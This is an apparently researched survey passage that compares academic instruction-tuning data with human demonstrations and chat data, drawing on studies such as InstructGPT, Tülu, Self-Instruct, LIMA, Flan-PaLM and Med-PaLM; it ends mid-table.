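The percentages are good evidence that the academic data was a poor match for OpenAI's customers, but weaker evidence that the mismatch caused the losses. If it did, the FLAN copy should have done about as well as the SFT model on classification and questions and much worse on stories and brainstorming, but Ouyang and colleagues don't break its results down by use case. Even if it had tied with the SFT model on the 18% of prompts that were classification or questions, it would still have had to win about 25% of the time on everything else, including stories, to reach its overall win rate of 29.8%. That is far more often than it would have won if the match between tasks were all that mattered.

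Variety is also a plausible explanation, although OpenAI's own demonstrations were not obviously varied. There were fewer than 13,000 prompts, and labelers wrote 89% of them, many reusing the same instruction with different examples. Training on these demonstrations still worked better than training on 896,000 examples from dozens of datasets. The prompts may well have covered more of what customers wanted, since labelers based some of them on uses that applicants had described. If so, the variety that matters is variety of purpose, and the number of examples or datasets is a bad measure of it.

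Neither explanation covers how the answers were written. The SFT model could have won because of its requests, its human-written answers or both, and this experiment can't separate the two effects. When Wang and colleagues built Super-NaturalInstructions a few months later, they complained that the contribution of InstructGPT's design choices was "opaque", and that outsiders could hardly study it because companies released so little of their data.

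### Was the test fair?

OpenAI designed the experiment, supplied the prompts, hired the judges and had a product to sell. Nobody else could repeat the experiment because the company released neither the training data nor the code. There are also several more specific reasons to doubt that it tested the models trained on FLAN and T0 data fairly.

**The test prompts came from OpenAI's own users.** People who sent requests to an early InstructGPT had presumably learned what it did well and used it less for what it did badly. Most of the RLHF data came from the same source, so InstructGPT was tested on familiar kinds of requests, even though they came from different customers.

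Ouyang and colleagues saw this problem, at least for plain GPT-3, and ran a second test on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3. Those prompts rely less on instructions. One has the heading "Baby name ideas for a boy", lists Alfred and Theo, and leaves the third line blank. The results hardly changed, although the larger InstructGPT models did slightly worse than before. This makes InstructGPT's lead over GPT-3 more credible. But Ouyang and colleagues don't report results on these prompts for the FLAN and T0 copies, so we don't know whether those would have done better or worse.

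The choice of prompts can determine which model scores higher. On Wang and colleagues' academic test, the much smaller Tk-Instruct beat InstructGPT by ten points. OpenAI's training even lowered some academic scores. On DROP, a set of questions that require reasoning about a passage, GPT-3 scored 27.5 without solved examples, the SFT model 15.8 and InstructGPT 15.2. Most of that drop occurred during training on demonstrations, before any reinforcement learning.

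Customers' requests are the better test of an assistant, though, because an assistant has to handle what people ask for, not just research tasks. It is unclear how well these customers represent the people who later used ChatGPT. For most of the project, OpenAI picked its customers from a waitlist that had begun with its own employees and their contacts.

**The labelers who compared the answers had also helped train InstructGPT.** They had written demonstrations and ranked outputs for it, so they may have preferred it because it was trained to match their tastes. OpenAI therefore hired a separate group of labelers who had produced no training data and had not taken its screening test. They preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original group did. OpenAI also trained reward models on data from four-fifths of its labelers and tested them on the rest. The models predicted the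 choices of the held-out labelers 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the labelers they had trained on, so most of what they learned was not specific to individual labelers.

The results from the new labelers again cover InstructGPT and GPT-3 but not the models trained on FLAN and T0. The new labelers would probably not have reversed a result of 78%, since they agreed closely with the old ones on everything else. But they came from the same two contracting firms, and this check would not detect a preference that both groups shared, such as one for a certain tone.

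**OpenAI used its reward model to choose which versions to test.** This probably didn't put the academic copies at a disadvantage, although the reward model was trained on rankings of answers from OpenAI's own models and might have misjudged answers in FLAN's style. OpenAI chose the SFT model the same way, and choosing the version that labelers would probably like best should help the academic copies. The reward model also had some training on academic data, because OpenAI built it from a smaller GPT-3 fine-tuned on nine public datasets, including BoolQ and OpenBookQA. The FLAN copy's score was flat after 400,000 examples, so choosing a different later version would probably have made little difference.

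**OpenAI tuned its own model more carefully.** It tried five learning rates and different numbers of passes over the data for the 175-billion-parameter SFT model, but only two learning rates for each copy trained on academic data. A longer search might have closed some of the gap, but turning a 29.8% win rate into an even match would have taken a large improvement. Ouyang and colleagues also had no particular reason to neglect a method they thought could be useful, since they wrote that the broadest model would combine both kinds of data.

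## Did the academic data have the wrong requests or the wrong answers?

OpenAI's comparison didn't show whether the requests or the answers had held back the copies of GPT-3 trained on FLAN and T0 data. Researchers outside the company soon began training models without reinforcement learning on public datasets, and several of their experiments changed mainly the requests or mainly the answers.

### Self-Instruct: varied requests with flawed answers

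*Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022) trained GPT-3 on instructions that GPT-3 itself had generated. The lead author, Yizhong Wang, had also led the work on Super-NaturalInstructions. The team thought such collections lacked variety because people who write instructions mostly think of popular research tasks. Their method had four steps:

1. The team and their labmates wrote a pool of 175 tasks, each with an instruction and one example.
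2. They showed GPT-3 eight instructions from the pool and had it continue the list. A base model's habit of following one request with another is useful here.
3. GPT-3 then generated an input, if the task needed one, and an answer. For classification tasks it generated the label first and then an input to match, because otherwise the inputs tended to favor one label.
4. Software discarded any instruction that overlapped too much with an existing one and added the rest to the pool.

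This produced 52,445 instructions with 82,439 examples. Only 22% of the instructions were classification tasks, and one of the answers is a letter in which a pet complains that its owner has become less affectionate. When a member of the team checked 200 examples, 92% of the instructions described a valid task, but only 58% of the answers were acceptable.

For comparison, the team also fine-tuned GPT-3 on 50,000 examples from T0's data and, separately, on 50,000 from Super-NaturalInstructions. The first of two tests used the 119 unseen research tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, this time without solved examples in the prompt. The model trained on Super-NaturalInstructions scored 49.5 in ROUGE-L, the model trained on self-generated data 39.9, and the one trained on T0 data 37.9.

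For the second test, members of the team wrote 252 new tasks for ordinary users, in areas such as email, social media, entertainment and programming. Each task's writer graded the models' answers from A (valid and satisfying) to D (irrelevant or invalid). The model trained on self-generated data beat those trained on the two academic datasets by a large margin. If answers with minor flaws count as acceptable, it came within five percentage points of text-davinci-001, a version of InstructGPT that OpenAI had trained on human demonstrations.

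The same small group wrote the original 175 tasks and the test tasks, and also did the grading, so their taste could have influenced the result. But T0's data is unlikely to have lost because its answers were wrong. They came from established research datasets, while about four in ten of GPT-3's answers were unacceptable. More likely reasons are the range of requests and the form of the answers, since a request for a letter in GPT-3's data was at least answered with a letter.

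### One base model, twelve datasets

*How Far Can Camels Go?* makes a much broader comparison. Wang and colleagues started from the same base model each time, the 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA, and fine-tuned a separate copy on each of twelve datasets. They also converted all the data to the same chat markup, the special tokens that mark which text is the user's and which is the assistant's. The paper is usually called the Tülu study, after the models the team went on to build.

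To test models on open-ended requests, the team used AlpacaEval, a set of 805 instructions. For each instruction, GPT-4 compares the model's answer with one from the reference model, text-davinci-003, a later OpenAI model trained with RLHF.

| Training data | Source of the answers | Average answer (tokens) | MMLU | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan V2 | Research datasets | 31.2 | 50.6 | 3.2% |
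| Super-NaturalInstructions | Research datasets | 38.7 | 49.7 | 4.2% |
| Self-Instruct | GPT-3 | 29.3 | 30.4 | 5.0% |
| CoT | Research datasets, with reasoning written by people | 53.2 | 44.2 | 6.0% |
| Unnatural Instructions | text-davinci-002 | 23.6 | 46.4 | 8.4% |
| Dolly | People | 91.3 | 45.6 | 13.7% |
| Code-Alpaca | text-davinci-003 | 67.8 | 42.5 | 15.8% |
| Alpaca | text-davinci-003 | 64.6 | 45.0 | 21.9% |
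| Baize | ChatGPT | 52.8 | 43.7 | 21.9% |
| Open Assistant | People | 212.5 | 43.3 | 58.1% |
| GPT4-Alpaca | GPT-4 | 161.8 | 46.9 | 63.1% |
| ShareGPT | Various chat models, in conversations that users shared | 357.8 | 49.3 | 70.5% |

*LLaMA 13B after training on each dataset, from the Tülu study. Before fine-tuning, its MMLU score was 42.3.*

Training on Flan V2, a sample of 100,000 examples from Google's enlarged FLAN collection, produced the best score on the MMLU exam and the worst on AlpacaEval. So damage to the model's knowledge can't explain its low AlpacaEval win rate. MMLU answers are single letters, which a model trained on FLAN has had plenty of practice giving. Training on ShareGPT, which contains open-ended conversations and no research datasets, produced an exam score within 1.3 points of Flan V2's, so it didn't damage the model's knowledge either.

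Several of the best datasets contain answers from models that had been through RLHF, which complicates any claim that data alone was enough. But people wrote Open Assistant from scratch, and a model trained on it reached 58.1%. Human authorship doesn't guarantee a good result, since people also wrote Dolly from scratch and a model trained on it reached only 13.7%. Dolly has less than half as many examples as Open Assistant, and its answers are less than half as long.

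The amount of training text doesn't explain the pattern. Flan V2 had about 3.1 million answer tokens and Alpaca about 3.4 million (number of examples times average length), yet Alpaca's win rate was almost seven times as high.

### How short answers produce a terse model

The datasets at the top and bottom of the table differ most obviously in the length of their prompts and answers. Flan V2 averages 356 tokens per prompt and 31 per answer, while ShareGPT averages 71 per prompt and 358 per answer. Prompts in research datasets tend to include a passage and call for a fact or a label, whereas people who use an assistant tend to write a line or two and want a page in reply.

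SFT on the exercise bike item makes the model more likely to answer "No" and then stop, because the target contains no explanation. After tens of thousands of such examples, the model has learned that answers usually end within a few words, and it may also give short answers to requests that call for much longer ones.

A simple calculation shows how strong the habit could be. Flan V2 has about one end marker for every 32 tokens of training answers, and ShareGPT has about one for every 359. If a model stopped with those probabilities after any token, regardless of the request, the chance that an answer would reach 100 tokens would be

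$$\left(1-\tfrac{1}{32}\right)^{100} \approx 4\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad \left(1-\tfrac{1}{359}\right)^{100} \approx 76\%$$

A real model's answer depends on the request, and FLAN's data includes summaries and translations as well as labels, so a model trained on it won't always stop after a word. But FLAN has few examples of a short question with a long answer.

Across the twelve datasets, the correlation between the average length of the training answers and the win rate is 0.91. Unnatural Instructions is an exception, because it has the shortest answers but still beat all the research datasets. CoT and Baize both have answers of about 53 tokens, but CoT won 6.0% of its comparisons and Baize won 21.9%. CoT consists of research tasks with worked reasoning, while Baize consists of conversations that ChatGPT generated. Since their answers are about equally long, something else about the data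 must have mattered, and the requests are an obvious candidate.

Some evidence also suggests that academic data teaches a model more about the form of the answer than about the instruction. *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?* (2023) trained LLaMA on Super-NaturalInstructions with simplified task definitions, which kept little beyond the kind of output allowed, and it scored only about three points lower than with the full definitions. By contrast, a model trained on Alpaca got much worse at writing tasks when given simplified definitions, so it must have been using the details.

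### Why did Self-Instruct do so badly in the second test?

Self-Instruct's data clearly beat T0's in the expert ratings, but it won only 5.0% of the AlpacaEval comparisons in the Tülu study. Different test requests can't be the whole reason, because almost a third of AlpacaEval consists of the same 252 user-style tasks used in the expert ratings.

Different scoring explains part of this. The experts judged whether an answer was acceptable, while AlpacaEval measures how often it is better than text-davinci-003's. Even text-davinci-001 wins only 15.2% of the time on the leaderboard on the project's page, *alpaca eval*, so a model could be nearly as good as text-davinci-001 and still rarely win. A short, correct answer might get an A from an expert but lose to a longer correct answer from text-davinci-003. Self-Instruct's training answers average 29 tokens, about the same as Flan V2's.

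The base model also changed, from GPT-3 to LLaMA. GPT-3 had written the Self-Instruct data, so it probably didn't learn many new mistakes from it, but LLaMA may well have copied GPT-3's mistakes. Training on Self-Instruct lowered LLaMA's MMLU score from 42.3 to 30.4 and its score on a programming test from 28.6 to 12.5. The Tülu team blame the poor quality of the data, since the original GPT-3 wrote it rather than an improved version.

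Self-Instruct still beat Flan V2 and Super-NaturalInstructions, but only by one or two points. With 805 instructions, the sampling error on scores this low is a bit under one point, so the lead is weak evidence that Self-Instruct was better. The two studies are largely consistent. Varied requests helped GPT-3 produce acceptable answers, but they weren't enough for LLaMA to compete with a model trained by RLHF when the training answers were short and often incorrect.

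### Does the judge just prefer long answers?

In the Tülu paper, a model's AlpacaEval win rate had a correlation of 0.96 with the average number of different tokens in its answers, which gave the team a reason to distrust the win rates. GPT-4, which judged the answers, may simply have scored long, varied text higher, and Flan V2 may have lost because its answers were short rather than because they were bad.

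GPT-4's preferences and human judgments sometimes disagreed. Eighteen researchers and students rated answers from four models. A 65-billion-parameter LLaMA trained only on human-written datasets gave acceptable answers more often than a 7-billion-parameter Tülu model, but the smaller model scored higher on AlpacaEval, 48.6% to 43.4%. The raters didn't assess the twelve single-dataset models, so there is no direct human check on Flan V2's 3.2%.

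*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) later measured the bias, using a version of the test with GPT-4 Turbo as both judge and reference. By definition, GPT-4 Turbo scores 50% against itself. Its win rate fell to 22.9% when it was asked to be concise and rose to 64.3% when it was asked for as much detail as possible. One extra sentence in the prompt probably didn't change the quality of the model's answers that much, though a short answer can leave out something useful.

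To correct for this, they fitted a statistical model to the judge's choices. In simplified form, the probability that the judge prefers a model's answer to the reference is

$$P = \sigma\!\left(q + \phi \tanh\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{s}\right) + d_x\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the function that turns log-odds into a probability, and $q$ is the gap in quality between the model and the reference. $\Delta$ is the difference in length between their answers, $s$ is the standard deviation of that difference, and $\phi$ is the strength of the judge's length preference. The $\tanh$ function flattens out, so each extra paragraph has less effect than the one before. The term $d_x$ adjusts for how hard the instruction $x$ is. Setting $\Delta$ to zero and averaging over the instructions estimates what the win rate would have been if the answers had been equally long.

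With this correction, GPT-4 Turbo's scores ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) showed that asking for different lengths could still move a model's corrected win rate between 23% and 29%. The correction did bring the ranking of models closer to that of Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on anonymous answers, raising the correlation from 0.94 to 0.98. But the correlation was already high, so the bias distorts individual scores more than it changes the ranking.

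The Tülu scores came before this correction, but the verbosity experiment gives a rough idea of how much length could explain. In log-odds, the swing from 22.9% to 64.3% is 1.8, while the gap between Flan V2 and ShareGPT is 4.3, so even a strong preference for length would account for less than half of the gap. The comparison is loose because the judges and references differ, and because a concise answer from GPT-4 Turbo is probably still longer than a typical answer from a model trained on FLAN. Verbosity also helped weaker models much less. An Alpaca model scored 2.0% when asked to be concise and 2.9% when asked for detail.

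Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Long Is More for Alignment*, tested the objection more directly. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on the 1,000 examples in Alpaca with the longest answers, and found that GPT-4 preferred this model to one trained on all 52,000 examples. Then they looked for signs that the judge was rewarding length alone:

- They asked people to compare the two models' answers without considering length. The model trained on long answers won 71.0% of 425 comparisons.
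- They blocked the end marker in the model trained on all of Alpaca until it had generated 150 tokens, which made its answers about as long as the other model's. Two different AI judges still preferred the model trained on long answers.
- They doubled the maximum answer length for their best Llama 2 7B model. Its answers became 38% longer on average, and its win rate fell very slightly.

The end-marker test is the most relevant to FLAN. Preventing a model trained on short answers from stopping didn't fix its answers, so stopping too early wasn't the only thing wrong with it. The test used Alpaca, whose answers are about twice as long as Flan V2's, but there is no obvious reason why a model trained on single-word labels would do better when forced to continue. Training on long answers seems to teach a model how to use the extra length, for instance by organizing a travel plan by day.

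The exact AlpacaEval numbers aren't very reliable, but the poor result for academic data is probably real. OpenAI's labelers also preferred the model trained on demonstrations to the one trained on FLAN, even though OpenAI had warned them against rambling answers.

### Which properties predict useful training data?

The twelve datasets differ in many ways, and later researchers have run far more experiments to look for the properties that matter. In *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models from 12 base models. Their main comparison used 1,000 examples from each of ten datasets, so dataset size was not a factor. Alpaca and UltraChat, a set of conversations generated by ChatGPT, generally improved results across twelve benchmarks. FLAN's data made most results worse, though an exception was a question-answering test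 close to FLAN's own content.

In the Tülu study, by contrast, Flan V2 raised the MMLU score by eight points. The Tülu team used 100,000 examples from a wide collection, while Harada and colleagues used 1,000 at a time from narrow groups of FLAN datasets, such as trivia and yes/no questions. FLAN's benefits may depend on the breadth of tasks that its designers emphasized.

The best predictor of success was perplexity, which measures how unexpected a text is to a model. For a text of $n$ tokens it is

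$$\text{PPL} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \log p(y_j \mid y_{<j})\right)$$

Datasets with low perplexity for the base model led to larger gains. A model that gives every token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4. Average length was only modestly related to performance. LIMA, a small curated dataset with long answers, helped less than Alpaca, whose examples are less than a third as long. Similarity between the topics of the training data and the test predicted very little.

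The perplexity result fits OpenAI's view that fine-tuning brings out abilities the base model already has. If the training text is close to what the model would write anyway, fine-tuning has less to change. But perplexity also depends on style. According to *Efficient Response Generation Strategy Selection for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025), step-by-step or repetitive answers can have low perplexity even when the model would be very unlikely to write that way unprompted. Once an explanation has begun, most of its words are easy to predict, whereas a bare label concentrates all the uncertainty in one or two tokens. So low perplexity could partly reflect fuller answers.

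In *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning* (October 2026), Necula, Gvadzabia and Serrano looked for useful examples within the academic collections. They sorted the examples in FLAN and Natural Instructions by the ratio of answer length to prompt length and split them into three groups with equal numbers of tokens. Models trained on the high-ratio group were the best at predicting held-out answers. Sorting by total length, the rarity of the words in the answer, or the similarity in meaning between prompt and answer did not work as reliably.

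One reason is that the model is trained to predict the answer but not the prompt, and answers make up about 8% of the tokens in Flan V2, compared with 83% in ShareGPT. For the same computing budget, ShareGPT therefore gives the model more training in how to answer.

This doesn't yet show that the high-ratio models were better assistants. When an AI judge scored their answers, the high-ratio group tended to do well, but the confidence intervals overlapped heavily. The main evidence is therefore perplexity on held-out data, which can be misleading. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) found that as training continued, perplexity on held-out answers got worse while the quality of the model's own answers got better. Selecting examples with high ratios also changes the mix of requests, since a task that needs a long answer is rarely a classification task.

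### New answers to the same requests

A better way to isolate the effect of the answers is to keep the requests and have a different model answer them. Two datasets in the Tülu table, Alpaca and GPT4-Alpaca, come close to this. Both have 52,002 examples and prompts that average 28 tokens, and *Evolution without Large Models* (2025) describes GPT4-Alpaca as the same method with GPT-4 as the teacher. The model trained on text-davinci-003's answers had a win rate of 21.9%, and the one trained on GPT-4's answers had a win rate of 63.1%.

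That is a large improvement from changing the answers, but GPT-4's answers were two and a half times as long. GPT-4 was also the judge and may favor answers like its own. Zhao and colleagues avoided most of the length problem when they had GPT-3.5 criticize and rewrite the answers in their set of 1,000 long Alpaca examples, which improved the answers' detail and structure. Llama 2 7B's win rate on the later version of AlpacaEval rose from 3.2% to 6.0%, while its answers became slightly shorter.

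Other experiments of this kind agree on the direction:

- The Self-Instruct team had text-davinci-003 answer their generated requests again and retrained GPT-3 on the result. In the expert ratings, the new model did 10% better.
- Zhou and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on 2,000 questions and answers from the website Stack Exchange. Filtering for answers with high votes and a suitable style raised the average helpfulness score by half a point on a six-point scale. The filter also removed some questions, so the requests didn't stay exactly the same.
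- Ma, Mizuki and colleagues (2025), in *Building Instruction-Tuning Datasets from Human-Written Instructions with Open-Weight Large Language Models*, took requests that people had sent to chatbots. Llama 3.1 8B scored 4.15 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, after training on the best of the original chatbots' answers. With new answers from the much larger Llama 3.1 405B, it scored 6.82.

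### New requests with the same source of answers

Ma and colleagues also ran the opposite experiment. A competing dataset, Magpie, gets its requests from a chat model. Researchers give the model only the markup that comes before a user's message, and the model fills in a message that a user might have sent. The same model then answers it. Ma and colleagues compared this data with real people's requests, using the same model to answer both and the same number of examples. After training, Llama 3.1 8B had these scores:

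| Model that wrote the answers | Examples | Model-written requests | Human-written requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 49,052 | 5.61 | 6.20 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 200,000 | 5.82 | 6.50 |

*MT-Bench scores out of 10, from Ma and colleagues.*

Real requests were better both times, by about 0.6 or 0.7 points. This gap is several times the variation between repeated runs of the test, but the team made these matched comparisons with only one base model.

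Zhou and colleagues tested the effect of variety in the requests by comparing their filtered Stack Exchange data with 2,000 wikiHow articles, where the answers are also good but every request is a "how to" question. The Stack Exchange data gave significantly better results. This is evidence against a simple preference for longer answers, because the wikiHow answers are more than three times as long. The team acknowledge that the two websites differ in other ways, so variety may not explain the whole gap. Increasing only the quantity of Stack Exchange data, up to sixteenfold, didn't improve the scores.

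In the experiments by Ma and colleagues, new answers raised the score by about 2.7 points and new requests by less than one. That ratio may not hold in general, because the new answers came from a model far stronger than most of the original chatbots, while Magpie's requests already resembled what people ask. FLAN's requests are much further from ordinary use, so replacing them could make a bigger difference.

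### Would better answers have been enough for FLAN?

Microsoft's Orca, from June 2023, kept FLAN's prompts but had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write long explanations in place of the short targets. This shows that academic prompts don't have to come with short answers. To measure what the explanations contributed, researchers would also need to train the same base model on the same prompts with the original targets, and ideally train another copy on ordinary users' requests with explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

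The CoT dataset in the Tülu table is a weaker version of the same idea. It adds human-written reasoning to research tasks, which makes the answers 70% longer than Flan V2's. LLaMA scored 40.0% on a set of school math problems after training on CoT, compared with 20.0% after training on Flan V2, but its AlpacaEval win rate rose only from 3.2% to 6.0%. Worked solutions are still short, and a model trained on them learns a style that suits arithmetic better than advice or stories.

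Zhou and colleagues were more selective when they built LIMA's 1,000 training examples. They included 50 from Super-NaturalInstructions because they thought a little academic data would add variety. Each came from a different task that involves writing, such as summarizing or changing the style of a text, and they edited some to match the tone of their own answers. In effect, they treated both the requests and the answers in the academic data as a problem, since they chose requests that resembled ordinary writing and then adjusted some of the answers.

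The Tülu results support that approach. Self-Instruct, which had varied requests but short, unreliable answers, reached 5.0%, and CoT, which had fuller answers to academic requests, reached 6.0%. The three datasets that scored above 50% all had open-ended requests and answers averaging more than 150 tokens. FLAN's answers were probably a bigger handicap than its requests, since a model that has learned to stop after a phrase will disappoint people whatever they ask. But longer answers to the same academic requests would have given the model little practice at writing a story or planning a trip.

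## Was the base model too small or too weak?

T0 had 11 billion parameters, while OpenAI built ChatGPT on a model from the GPT-3.5 series, which succeeded the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. T0's base model may have had too little ability for fine-tuning to bring out, but that can't be the whole explanation. Labelers preferred GPT-3 trained on demonstrations to GPT-3 trained on FLAN data, and they preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the plain 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Academic instruction tuning might still have produced a good assistant from a base model much stronger than GPT-3.

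OpenAI has not published the size or training data of GPT-3.5, so outsiders have to judge the model from test scores. *OPT-IML* (Iyer, Lin and colleagues, 2022) lists results on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 difficult tasks from BIG-bench. GPT-3 scored 33.6, and code-davinci-002, an early GPT-3.5 model, scored 52.8. ChatGPT therefore probably started from a much stronger model than InstructGPT did.

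### The chatbot Google built from FLAN's base model

LaMDA-PT, the 137-billion-parameter base model for FLAN, had already trained on a great deal of conversation. According to Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022), in *LaMDA*, the pretraining data contained 1.12 billion dialogues as well as nearly 3 billion documents. Google turned this model into a chatbot, LaMDA, in four main steps:

1. Crowdworkers held 6,400 conversations with the model. Other crowdworkers marked whether each reply was sensible, specific and interesting. A separate set of 8,000 conversations covered safety.
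2. Google trained the model to predict these ratings.
3. The predictions picked out 800,000 good turns from 2.5 million turns of dialogue in the pretraining data, and Google fine-tuned the model to produce replies like them.
4. In use, the model generates several replies. Software discards those with a poor predicted safety rating and sends the user the one with the best predicted quality.

Google also trained LaMDA to look up facts with a search tool.

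Crowdworkers judged 92.3% of the fine-tuned LaMDA's replies sensible. Thoppilan and colleagues estimate that a model without fine-tuning might have to be orders of magnitude larger to do as well. A sensible reply isn't necessarily useful, since a program that answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "Ok" scores 70% for sensibleness. But the team also gave the models roles such as teaching and recommending content, and the fine-tuned models were significantly more helpful than base models given the same opening dialogue.

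So FLAN's base model could support a conversation, and the dialogues that Google used to train it for this were already in its pretraining data. But LaMDA was not an assistant like ChatGPT, and its raters mostly judged chat and factual claims. Its training also used human ratings, so the dialogues alone may not explain its conversational ability. FLAN and LaMDA may also have used slightly different versions of the base model, since Wei and colleagues report 2.49 trillion pretraining tokens and Thoppilan and colleagues report 2.81 trillion.

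### Academic instruction tuning on larger and better base models

Google's next academic models used the Flan 2022 collection. It combines the original FLAN data, P3 and Super-NaturalInstructions with new dialogue, programming and step-by-step reasoning tasks (Longpre et al.). The reasoning tasks make up about 1% of the mix, and the three older collections and the new dialogue and programming tasks make up the rest.

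Google used this collection to train Flan-T5, from the same base model as T0, and Flan-PaLM, from a much larger base model called PaLM. Meta did something similar with its own base model, OPT, and 1,991 tasks from eight collections. This table shows how the models did before and after academic instruction tuning:

| Base model | Parameters | BIG-Bench Hard | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 11 billion | 29.5 → 45.3 | 25.9 → 54.9 |
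| OPT | 30 billion | 28.4 → 30.9 | 26.1 → 43.2 |
| OPT | 175 billion | 30.2 → 35.7 | 34.2 → 47.1 |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 37.4 → 47.5 | 55.1 → 59.6 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 49.1 → 57.9 | 71.3 → 73.5 |

*Scores in percent with a few solved examples in the prompt, from Iyer and colleagues.*

Larger base models usually gave better results within a family, but size did not reliably predict results across families. The tuned T5 beat a tuned OPT that had 16 times as many parameters. One likely reason is that T5 had trained on about a trillion tokens and OPT on only 180 billion, although the two also differ in design and tuning tasks.

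T0's size didn't limit its test scores, either. On BIG-Bench Hard, T0++ scored 13.0, well below its own base model, while Flan-T5, trained from the same base model, scored 45.3. Much of this gap is probably due to the test prompts, which included solved examples, while T0's training never did. On MMLU without examples, the gap was smaller, with T0++ at 46.7 and Flan-T5 at 53.7.

The new collections also cast doubt on the FLAN team's finding that instruction tuning harms models of 8 billion parameters or fewer. In *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* (Singhal, Azizi and colleagues, 2022), tuning the 8-billion-parameter PaLM on the Flan 2022 collection raised its accuracy on medical licensing-exam questions from 25.7%, about chance, to 35.4%. PaLM and FLAN's base model, LaMDA-PT, both continue text from left to right, so that design doesn't explain why tuning harmed the smaller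 FLAN models.

Adding more tasks also kept helping, though each extra task helped less. Longpre and colleagues trained five sizes of T5 on between 8 and 1,836 tasks. MMLU scores rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of tasks, so going from 900 tasks to 1,800 added about as much as going from 9 to 18. Only the smallest model did best with fewer than all 1,836 tasks.

By late 2022, researchers had tried academic instruction tuning on a base model three times the size of GPT-3, with about 30 times as many tasks as the original FLAN. The resulting model, Flan-PaLM, outscored text-davinci-003 on BIG-Bench Hard, 57.9 to 50.9. Text-davinci-003 is AlpacaEval's reference model, and in the Tülu study it beat each model trained on academic data more than 90% of the time. If the base model had been the main obstacle, Flan-PaLM should have been an excellent assistant.

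### How good were Flan-PaLM's open-ended answers?

The paper that introduced Flan-PaLM included human judgments of open-ended answers. Longpre and colleagues, some of whom also worked on that paper, cite it as evidence that academic instruction tuning alone can lead a model to give answers people prefer. But the versions of GPT-3 that OpenAI tuned on academic tasks also improved on their base model, and they still lost to the version trained on demonstrations.

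The medical study by Singhal and colleagues is a more direct test of what was missing. Flan-PaLM, which has 540 billion parameters, answered 67.6% of the US licensing-exam questions correctly, more than 17 points above the previous record. The team then gave it 140 questions of the kind patients ask, such as "How serious is atrial fibrillation?", and had clinicians judge its written answers without knowing where they came from. They judged that only 61.9% of the model's answers agreed with the scientific consensus, compared with 92.9% of answers written by other clinicians.

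To improve the answers, the team collected 40 example questions with answers written by clinicians. They froze all of Flan-PaLM's parameters and trained only a short series of numbers to put in front of every prompt. These numbers work like opening text but don't have to correspond to real words. The team called the result Med-PaLM.

| Clinicians' judgment of the answers | Flan-PaLM | Med-PaLM |
|---|---|---|
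| Agrees with the scientific consensus | 61.9% | 92.9% |
| Shows correct recall of medical knowledge | 76.3% | 95.4% |
| Leaves out important information | 47.2% | 15.1% |
| Contains incorrect or inappropriate content | 16.1% | 18.7% |
| Could lead to harm | 29.7% | 5.8% |

*From Singhal and colleagues.*

Med-PaLM has the same parameters as Flan-PaLM plus a prefix trained on 40 examples, so any additional medical knowledge could only have come from those examples. The largest improvement was in completeness. Nearly half of Flan-PaLM's answers left out something important, as one might expect from a model trained mostly on short targets. Med-PaLM's answers were fuller but contained slightly more incorrect material, so the examples mainly led the model to use more of its knowledge and did not reduce its errors.

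This is good evidence that a strong base model can give poor open-ended answers because of its fine-tuning. It covers only medicine, though, and a single clinician judged each answer. The 40 examples also came from the same three collections of questions as the test, so Med-PaLM had been trained on that kind of question. Clinicians didn't judge answers from untuned PaLM, so the study can't show whether academic instruction tuning had made the answers better or worse. That tuning may have helped Med-PaLM, which was built on the tuned model.

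### Why did Meta leave dialogue out?

OPT-IML, Meta's instruction-tuned version of OPT, is the closest public match to the copies of GPT-3 that OpenAI tuned on academic tasks. The largest OPT model has the same number of parameters as GPT-3 and performs about as well on standard tests. Academic instruction tuning raised its average score on 14 such tests from 61.4 to 68.2 when the prompts contained no solved examples. Iyer and colleagues, who trained OPT-IML, didn't have people judge its open-ended answers.

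The OPT-IML team tried to make a smaller, 30-billion-parameter version of its model more conversational by adding about 320,000 dialogues from the training data of BlenderBot 3, Meta's chatbot. The dialogues made up 0.5% of the training mix. The model's average score without solved examples in the prompt fell from 46.0 to 44.8. Its score on word analogies fell from 17.2 to 10.4, and the team found that it had become worse at giving the single word or fixed phrase the test required. The team left the dialogues out of the final models.

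That was a reasonable decision for a model meant for research tasks, and an assistant should also be able to answer in one word when asked. But the tests could detect the harm from dialogue data much more easily than the benefits. Google's tests had a similar limitation. When Longpre and colleagues ranked the parts of the Flan 2022 collection by their effect on MMLU, removing the dialogue data lowered the score by only 0.2 points. A team that chooses its data this way will get better test scores from a larger base model, but has little reason to add the data an assistant needs.

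T0 may have been particularly weak at conversation. On the dialogue dataset Blended Skill Talk, it scored 6.2 in ROUGE-L, while OPT scored about 15 before any tuning. Iyer and colleagues suggest that the encoder-decoder design T0 inherited from T5 could make it harder to generalize to new writing tasks. The gap could also reflect short replies from T0, which would lower its score, or OPT's training on Reddit conversations. Still, T5 could be made into a chatbot. *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models for Natural Language Generation Tasks* (2024) describes FastChat-T5, which its developers made by training a 3-billion-parameter Flan-T5 on ShareGPT conversations.

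### How much is a better base model worth?

In the Tülu study, Wang and colleagues measured the effect of the base model directly by training four base models, each with about 7 billion parameters, on the same mix of seven datasets, which included Flan V2, Open Assistant and ShareGPT.

| Base model | Pretraining tokens | MMLU | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 180 billion | 32.6 | 25.9% |
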